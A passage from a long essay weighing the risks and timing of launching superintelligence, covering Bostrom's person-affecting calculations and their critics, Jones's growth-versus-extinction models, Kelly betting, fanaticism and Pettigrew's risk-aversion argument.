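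Growing rich enough to buy much more safety is also slow compared with recent progress in AI, since incomes take 35 years to double at 2% a year. If AI itself made everyone rich quickly, the money might still come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that an AI whose values became fixed before anyone recognized the danger might never take the necessary precautions.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives Andreessen little support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technology. In their model, growth helps largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

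### Speeding up protection first

The main result also applies only when progress speeds up evenly. In one example, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology makes life more dangerous. Civilization may survive if that technology advances slowly enough for protection to get ahead, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances too fast for protection ever to catch up. Speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace would be closer to this example than to an even speed-up.

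Differential development, which Bostrom recommended in 2002, would put protection first instead. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, lists it as an alternative both to accelerating through the time of perils and to shutting AI down. The Forethought essay recommends it if advancing everything turns out to be bad. But Ord warns progress enthusiasts that they may not like the result, because if progress as a whole does harm while some parts do good, the other parts must do more harm than the whole, and people might have to delay them.

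Buterin's d/acc is a version of this policy for people who like technology and distrust central power. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. He wants faster work on defenses such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines, secure software and better ways to check information. He prefers defenses that people can use without putting anyone in charge, because an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also dominate them. This addresses Verdon's fear of tyranny without relying on everything speeding up together.

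In the launch model's example with a 19-year wait, better defenses that halved the background risk would make waiting safer and lengthen the best wait to 24 years. If safety research went twice as fast instead, the best wait would shrink to 12 years. Either improvement would raise the chance of a good future from 97.4% to about 98.5%. Differential development can therefore justify launching later or sooner, depending on whether it speeds up defenses or safety research.

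Treating protective technologies differently from dangerous ones requires people to tell them apart, often long before anyone has built them. The blog post replying to Ord gives the example of early nuclear physicists, who couldn't foresee everything their research would lead to. But people don't need to classify every discovery correctly to recognize that some technologies, such as air filters, are unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

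Defenses of this kind also work better against people who misuse AI than against an AI that can outthink its defenders. In January 2025 Buterin proposed a fallback for the second case, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new permission every week from several international bodies. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could stop a rival's machines while keeping their own running.

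## How much risk is acceptable when only living people count

Most of the reasons for waiting given so far depend on people who don't exist yet. Bostrom saw in 2003 that the case for caution would be weaker if those people didn't count. In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, he considers what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. His answer depends on whether anyone now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling the stars.

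If nobody could live beyond a normal lifespan, extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people living at the time, or 240 billion years of life. Bostrom considered this loss comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. The 10¹⁶ future lives in his most cautious estimate would contain about four million times as many years of life.

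But medicine might learn to stop ageing within the lifetimes of some people alive today. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%, given the poor record of technological forecasts. How much those people would gain is harder to guess. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, but future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and extra amounts of these could lose value more slowly than extra money does.

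Someone who counts only living people would want humanity to survive and would also want those people to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom concluded that such a person should emphasize speed and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He published detailed calculations of that tradeoff 23 years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

### Forty years against 1,400

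In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die without a major advance in medicine.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

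(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the comparison would be between 60 years and 40, and the limit would be 33%.

The general condition also allows for a change in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If people gained only 20 years, doubling their quality of life would raise the limit from 33% to 67%.

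The 97% therefore depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Bostrom calls that figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure assumes that the treatments would arrive soon after the launch and reach everyone. A cure that reached only the rich would justify much less risk to everybody else.

### Waiting for a safer launch

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while safety research continues. When Bostrom adds it, the highest risk at which people should launch becomes

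(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (k + m₀)

where k is again the rate at which research lowers the danger. This is nearly the risk tolerance of the earlier launch model, with each person's own chance of dying in place of the background risk. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, 25 times the 0.1% background risk used before.

Counting only living people is enough to reverse the advice, even with the same forecast of AI risk. In the earlier example, a launch risk of 10% halved every five years, and on the impersonal view it was best to wait 19 years, until the risk fell to 0.7%. Under Bostrom's formula, the acceptable risk is about 15%, so people should launch at once. If they waited the 19 years, nearly four in ten of them would die first, and average life expectancy would be about 880 years instead of 1,260.

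The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for short waits, though. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.8% of everyone alive. Bostrom gets the higher rate by treating a child as equally likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. With 0.8%, the tolerance in this example falls to about 5%, and the best wait is around five years, still far shorter than 19 years.

The acceptable risk also depends on a person's age. Suppose research removes 10% of the danger each year and people care only about how long they live. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying in the coming year should accept a launch risk of up to 32%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so launching this year would not make them safer, and they should wait for the danger to fall.

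Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to do better with an early launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date even earlier. If life much beyond 70 added little, the best date would instead be later, because the young would have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that premise, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

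### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes the value he assigns to future years. The table shows the best number of years to wait in four cases, calculated with the formulas in his appendices.

| Launch risk today and its yearly fall | Years of life only | Discounted at 3% a year | Discounted, with life twice as good after launch | The same, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
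| 20%, falling by 10% | 0.7 | 2.6 | none | 1.1 |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 50%, falling by 5% | 8.8 | 15.3 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| 50%, falling by 1% | none | 29 | none | 4.4 |

In the third case, with years of life counted equally, people would launch after about nine years at a risk of 32%. In the last, they would launch immediately at a risk of 50%, because research would take 69 years to halve that risk and most of them would be dead by then.

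Discounting makes people more cautious here because the extra centuries lose most of their value. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. Success then less than doubles the value of life, instead of multiplying it by 35, so the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never drops from 97% to 44%.

In the earlier launch model, discounting had the opposite effect, cutting the wait from 19 years to two. That model gave the years before launch no value, so delay postponed everything good. Bostrom counts those years, and if they are as good as the years after launch, an impatient person has little reason to hurry. If life after launch is much better, an impatient person again has reason to launch sooner. In the second case, doubling the quality of life after launch barely changes the 9.4-year wait without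 discounting, but with discounting the wait falls to 6.7 years.

With no discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, the acceptable risk can't go above about 19%, however much the quality of life improves. People who expect a much better life have a strong reason to make sure they live to see it, and a failed launch would prevent that, just as dying of old age would.

Risk aversion makes people wait longer. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by making each additional year worth less than the one before, using a rate from health economics at which doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Without discounting, 1,400 years are worth 14 times as much as 40 years at this rate, and the now-or-never limit on acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 93%.

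That rate comes from research on ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for a life of 1,400 years. Someone who valued such a life only twice as much as 40 more years should accept at most a 50% risk.

### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Bostrom's advice to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence) quickly and then pause comes from a version of the model that includes the burst of safety progress he expects once AGI exists. He supposes that safety progress will be very fast for a few weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, roughly at its old pace for several years, and then very slow indefinitely.

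If Bostrom is right, a short pause at the start of this productive period removes a lot of danger while relatively few people die waiting. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. Speeding up the work before AGI can even be worthwhile, because researchers then reach the productive period sooner. In one of his examples, AGI would normally be five years away, but the best launch comes after 1.3 years.

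All this assumes that the burst of progress will happen. The plan also requires people to stop when stopping is hardest, when they have a working system and competitors are close behind. Clark, in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter about AI research, suggests that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early hurts and grabbing too late lets the knife do damage below.

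Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later. Governments might write rules that added paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programs, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. An international ban could lead some countries to cheat and others to accuse them of it. Or, if people warned of disaster, failed to get a pause, and no disaster followed, they might lose their credibility.

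Several of these are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and some count against asking for one now. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

He does not withdraw maxipok either. He leaves the impersonal view for future work, which he has since said might never get done. He also sets aside the moral status of digital minds, who make up most of the people in his larger estimates of the future population. His 2003 and 2026 conclusions are compatible, because the 2003 paper already recommended speed to some utilitarians and safety to others.

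### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

One reader of the 2026 paper objected by restating the 97% limit as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so this scores the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people, the 240 million survivors would live about 336 billion years in total, slightly more than the 320 billion everyone would have lived otherwise.

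Almost anyone would call this monstrous. The reader argued that the gamble is worse if you care at all about later generations, because the 240 million could have descendants, while a failed launch would probably leave nobody.

Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to argue that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy and leaves out fairness and risk aversion. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that a lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

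These points about the lottery are fair, but the reader answered that the more elaborate models lead to similar bargains at lower levels of risk, such as the launch at 32% above. Adding up years of life treats a one-in-three chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in three. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than that needs another reason to accept the gamble.

### What living people want

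Some critics accept that only existing people count but object that Bostrom considers only how long and pleasant their lives are. People want other things too, and many want humanity to continue after they die. Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years at the cost of being unable to have children, so that history ends with them. He asks whether that would be bad. Measured by expected years of life for existing people, it would be an excellent choice.

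Bostrom discusses concern for other people. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while children may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks these preferences might roughly cancel out. That may be true among people already born, but concern for grandchildren who don't exist yet also favors a later launch, and no matching concern favors an earlier one.

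Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result. The reader who restated the 97% limit also proposed supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would drop from 32% to 16%.

Bostrom has replied that real governments are closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That is true, but it doesn't determine how much weight governments should give to extinction. Voters can care far more about pensions than about the year 3000 and still think it would be terrible if no one were alive then.

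He has also said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, and that he regards it as one possible part of a more complicated morality. Philosophers disagree about whether the view can work. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two to argue that such views either face versions of the problems that impersonal views face or are not very person-affecting.

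The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is less willing to treat the paper as an exercise. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown reckless conclusions, and says that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later. He points out that in some cases the model favors an immediate launch at a 95% risk. (This happens when safety research achieves nothing, since the limit is then 97% again.)

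Häggström's strongest point is about consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't insist on unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance of living to 1,000. If he is right, launching based on Bostrom's figures would mean overruling the people the launch was meant to benefit.

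Living people might also get longer lives some other way, and Bostrom allows that treatments for ageing could justify a much later launch. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years might make sense, because most of them could still expect to be alive. His main calculations don't include a probability for such a breakthrough, and a person with good reason to expect one should tolerate less risk from AI now.

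These calculations also assume that death is the worst possible outcome. Several readers worried about permanent servitude to an AI or to the people who controlled it, which could be worse. If failure were as bad as success was good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%, even with 1,400 years of life at stake.

### How much risk extra wealth can justify

Accelerationists promise abundance as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk a planner who wants to maximize expected well-being would accept in exchange for abundance. In his first model, running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

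The planner should keep the AI running until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

With these figures, the right-hand side is 10. In the United States today, the usual estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000. The left-hand side is therefore about 6. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose, and the planner stops when it reaches 10. The number of people cancels out, as it did in the launch model.

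How soon the planner stops the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which they call logarithmic utility. Under that assumption, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Now suppose that each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before. If well-being is 6 today, it rises to 6.5 after one doubling and 6.75 after two, but it can never exceed 7. The planner stops the AI after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the AI were twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, the ratio would be 5 and the planner would never start it under either assumption.

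In Jones's second model, the only risk comes at the moment AI is launched. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept. The curvature, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value. A γ of 1 is the logarithmic case, and with a γ of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much value as the one before.

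| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth, because people soon run out of things worth buying. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change how many years people can expect to live, and an extra year doesn't lose its value just because people are rich.

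A short calculation accounts for most of the effect. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and people die at a rate of 1% a year, so the weight on the future falls by 2% a year. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5% and makes the future worth a third more. The planner should accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything in exchange, before counting any extra consumption.

So an accelerationist who expects AI mainly to make people richer has a weak case for running large risks, unless extra wealth stays unusually valuable as people get richer. The case is much stronger for someone who expects AI to cure ageing. Andreessen's point about deaths from delay therefore supports haste better than his promise of abundance does.

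Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, but reduces it from 7% to 3% if the death rate stays the same. The increase seems to contradict maxipok, since Jones's planner does count future generations.

It happens because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so longer lives permanently increase the population. In a simpler example, Jones shows that doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive, and that a utilitarian should accept a risk of up to 50% to achieve this. But if land or energy limits how many people can live at once, as in Bostrom's estimates of ten billion per star, longer lives leave room for fewer births and the total hardly changes. The planner is also choosing between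 AI now and no AI ever. A planner who could get the same long lives by waiting for a safer launch would have much less reason to accept the risk.

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the danger is lower. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post for effective altruists, extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the pause results. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

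### Paying to make AI safer

People who want an early launch for their own sake should also be willing to pay a lot to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and calculates how much a selfish population would spend to reduce the danger. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

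How much people should spend depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, they should spend 29.5%.

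Nobody has measured how well spending to reduce AI risk works, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other uncertain quantities. The optimal amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic of Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

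These percentages show that a person needn't care about the far future to want much more safety research, though the exact figures aren't reliable, given the inputs. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on prevention, and that democratic governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

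Spending on safety can also shorten the wait. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, with a 19% risk at launch. If extra research made the risk fall by 20% a year, the best wait would be about seven years, and the risk at launch would be 10%.

In an interview for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) asked Jones why companies don't already slow down. Jones described a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory keeps racing because it expects the others to continue whatever it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are. He has suggested taxing the processors used for AI and spending the money on safety research.

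## Gambles that risk everything for a larger future

In January 2022 Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's largest donors, whether a utilitarian should gamble with the whole world. In the interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried agrees that he is a fairly pure utilitarian and says he feels "very strongly" that utilitarians should be risk-neutral about social welfare. A risk-neutral person judges a gamble only by its expected value, so a 50% chance of two good worlds is as good as one good world for certain.

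Cowen then asks whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, a double-or-nothing game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried raises a caveat and then accepts "the pure hypothetical", though he never gives a plain yes. When Cowen objects that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replies that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence". Cowen reposted the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), after the judge sentencing Bankman-Fried for fraud called him a man "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on Earth.

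Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds:

expected number of Earths = 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

chance that anything survives = 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.12%

The whole 22% gain in expected size comes from a one-in-840 chance of ending up with 1,024 Earths. Someone who wants to maximize it should still accept the eleventh round, and every round after that, because each one raises expected size by another 2%.

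Bankman-Fried's caveat was that the two Earths must be in universes that don't interact. Otherwise, he said, people from the first Earth might have colonized the second eventually, so the copy wouldn't double the value. This is a large concession for anyone who believes in the cosmic future, because one planet is enough to start settling the galaxies, and a second in the same universe would mostly provide a head start and a backup. Gambles on AI are limited in the same way. A successful launch might bring the galaxies within reach sooner, but it wouldn't create more of them. Even a risk-neutral utilitarian should turn down most such gambles if waiting would lead to the same galaxies more safely.

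### Expected size and growth rate

Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) offered a good answer to Cowen's game long before Cowen proposed it. Kelly imagines a gambler who receives baseball results early over a private but noisy wire, so some of the results are wrong. Betting everything each time would maximize the gambler's expected capital, but someone who did so indefinitely would end up "broke with probability one". Kelly therefore looked for the stake that maximizes the long-run growth rate of capital.

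Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction f of all capital on an even-money bet that wins with probability p. Capital then grows by a factor of 1 + f after a win and shrinks by a factor of 1 − f after a loss, so the average growth rate per bet is

p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, which is now called the Kelly criterion. With a 51% chance of winning, the best stake is 2%. Staking 2% of the world in each round of Cowen's game would increase its expected size by only 0.4% over ten rounds, but even ten straight losses would leave 82% of it intact. With stakes above about 4%, the world would shrink in the long run, even though every bet would still have a positive expected return.

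Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* describes a gambler who has a two-thirds chance of winning each day for 20 days. Betting everything every day multiplies the expected fortune by 315 but leaves the gambler with nothing in 99.97% of cases. Betting a third of the fortune each day typically triples it over the 20 days.

"Maximize growth" can therefore mean two things that lead to opposite advice. Someone maximizing expected size would accept every round of Cowen's game, and would also take the earlier path of 3% annual growth with an 85% chance of ending civilization. Someone maximizing the long-run growth rate would refuse both. Accelerationists haven't settled which they mean. Verdon's wish for civilization to hold together as long as possible fits the growth rate better, and an accelerationist who meant that would be at least as averse to ruin as Bostrom.

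Scott Alexander's blog post *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, on Astral Codex Ten, applies the idea to technology. He thinks science and technology are great bets, and that society should have accepted the risk of another Chernobyl or two in exchange for abundant nuclear power. Society recovered from leaded gasoline and thalidomide, but "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%", and he doesn't think anyone should stake everything even on a great bet. He adds that this can't be an absolute rule, because every new technology, including the first vaccine, has had some tiny chance of killing everyone.

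That exception is a problem for the Kelly criterion. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything, however small, makes a gamble infinitely bad. Since no option eliminates the risk of extinction, every option scores minus infinity, and a 1% risk of ruin ranks the same as a 50% risk, as it does under maximin. One could repair the criterion by minimizing the chance of ruin first and using growth to break ties, but the result would be very close to maxipok.

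Kelly also assumed that the gambler can reinvest winnings and choose how much to stake. He contrasts this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximize expected winnings, since a loss one week doesn't reduce next week's stake. Investing in start-ups is similar, because the economy can still fund the next one after a failure. Developers can't limit the stake to 2% with an AI that might kill everyone, although they can get closer to a small stake by testing the system where its failure would do limited damage.

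### When the bet comes only once

Kelly's argument depends on a long run of bets. He conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. His mathematics can't be used to decide how to make that comparison for a single launch of advanced AI.

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades making related objections. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts most of them but still thinks the method is valuable to investors. He ran a thousand simulations of a Kelly bettor making 700 favorable bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. The median bettor turned $1,000 into about $17,000, but one finished with $18. Kelly stakes are best over any finite number of bets for someone who values every doubling of a fortune equally,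 as Ferguson shows, but anyone who values fortunes differently needs a different rule.

Bankman-Fried valued large gains more than the Kelly criterion assumes. Elm Wealth (2022) reproduces a Twitter thread from December 2020 in which he considers a single bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. For someone with $100,000, the Kelly stake is $10,000, but he would bet about $50,000 because his utility is "closer to linear". In the same thread, quoted in *on kelly and altruism*, he explains that he wouldn't care about buying 10,000 new cars, but he is giving his extra money away.

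Risking everything for a larger payoff is reasonable for a donor whose fortune is small compared with the world's problems. The donor's last million dollars may do nearly as much good as the first, and if the donor goes broke, other donors still have their money. Neither point applies to a bet with the whole world, because nobody would be left to carry on after a loss.

A gamble that looks like a single bet can also be part of a series. Suppose civilization adopts every technology that makes the future 2% better at a 1% risk of ruin. Each decision raises expected value by about 1%. After five hundred of them, expected value is about 130 times its original level, but the chance that civilization has survived is 0.7%. AI belongs to such a series if a successful launch would be followed by more powerful systems that are each dangerous too.

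### How many Earths are enough

Someone who follows maxipok and counts one Earth as an OK outcome would refuse Cowen's first round. They would also have to refuse a future a million times better if it added even a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe.

But settling for one Earth may itself be a catastrophe, of the kind Bostrom calls flawed realization. Suppose Cowen's ten rounds are offered only once, and anything less than 1,024 Earths counts as failure. Refusing then guarantees failure, so a follower of maxipok should play all ten rounds for the 0.12% chance of success. They would stop after one round if two Earths were enough, or after two rounds if four were needed.

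Maxipok is therefore a cautious rule only when its standard for success is fairly low, or when people can meet a high standard safely, for instance by waiting for better odds.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Following maxipok never means accepting a lower chance of an OK outcome in exchange for a larger future. Bostrom's argument for prioritizing maxipok is more vulnerable to such gambles, because it multiplies tiny probabilities by vast numbers. For example, he valued reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point above saving a billion lives.

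Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. A fanatic thinks that for any good outcome, there is a tiny chance of something enormously better that would be worth more. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) includes the corresponding claim about disasters, that for any bad outcome, there is a tiny chance of something so terrible that the chance itself would be worse. Fanaticism can therefore support either side of the dispute over AI. One person can cite a tiny chance that a new chip leads to extinction, another can cite a tiny chance that delaying it leads to permanent stagnation, and both chances are too small for evidence to settle which is larger.

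Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the alternatives to fanaticism are strange too. In their story, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time, which looks like an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that chance, and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the chance of success by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

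Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that every trade is worth making, because it then favors giving up a certain good for almost no chance of a larger one. A timid theory implies that some trade is not worth making, so a minute increase in risk can outweigh any possible gain. The only alternative is to accept that each trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the original, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

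Expected value theory is reckless whenever there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. An obvious response is to set a limit, so that additional good lives eventually add almost nothing. Suppose that no future can be worth more than a trillion good lives. Bostrom's reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is then worth at most a hundred-millionth of one life. But a reduction of a full percentage point could still be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. The limit would therefore defeat Bostrom's most extravagant claim but leave a strong case for any reduction in risk large enough that people could hope to measure it.

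A limit doesn't guarantee caution, though. If each Earth added the same value up to a limit of a thousand, an expected value maximizer would play nine rounds of Cowen's game, with a 0.23% chance of surviving them all, before refusing to risk the resulting 512 Earths.

Putting a limit on total value also makes distant events matter in odd ways. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough good lives had already been lived in remote galaxies, the total might be near its limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have only trivial value. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, and concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible by comparison.

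Another argument against timidity imagines a raffle that gives a machine a 10% chance of being switched on. If it is switched on, it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000, but it then has a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving only 999. That's clearly an improvement. So is a version that saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. Every change looked worthwhile, but together they cut the chance of saving anyone from 10% to 9.9%. Timid theories sometimes imply that no number of extra lives could justify such a cut.

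One could instead ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion. But ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so ignoring them all would make even a 50% chance of ten happy years worthless. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes, good or bad, except to break ties, but they find this version implausible too. A threshold could also lead a million people to skip precautions that each reduce the risk by one in a billion, even though the precautions together would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

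Infinite outcomes are a problem for reckless theories, which rank any chance of an infinitely good outcome above every finite good. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that utilitarian arithmetic became hard for him to think about at this point, and that he knew of nobody who had thought the problem through and come away satisfied. The forum post *Summary*, on Christian Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, describes a middle position called permissivism, on which neither the long shot nor the sure thing has to be better. Permissivism avoids both extremes, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between the two options.

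This weakens Bostrom's claim that existential risk should come before nearly everything else more than it weakens his advice about AI. In the launch example, waiting reduced the risk from 10% to 0.7%, and a person can care about that reduction without being a fanatic.

### When risk aversion favors extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that more risk aversion could make people less eager to prevent extinction, though Bankman-Fried's willingness to play Cowen's game might suggest the opposite. His reason is that extinction isn't the worst thing that could happen. Humanity might survive for a billion years in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy, which is close to what Verdon fears.

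Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. It replaces the probability x of doing at least as well as some outcome with xᵏ, where a higher k means more risk aversion. When k is 1.5, a 50% chance counts as about 35%, so a birdwatcher would rather be sure of seeing 36 new species than have a 50% chance of seeing 100. The table shows Pettigrew's illustrative figures, with the weight each future gets at this value of k.

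| Future | Value in years of very happy life | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

By probability alone, the long happy future counts for a hundred times as much as the long miserable one, but with the new weights the miserable future counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one. Pettigrew imagines a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and another that raises it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Each charity changes the probabilities of the remaining futures in proportion. A risk-neutral donor should support the first charity, which adds about a billion happy years in expectation, while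 a donor with a k of 1.5 should support the second.

Under the same theory, a k of only about 1.03 is enough to reject Cowen's first round. With Pettigrew's figures, extinction becomes preferable at about 1.41, so someone with a k between these values can refuse the game and still want humanity to survive. The 1.41 figure depends heavily on his guesses, and would rise to about 1.9 if the long miserable future were ten times less likely.

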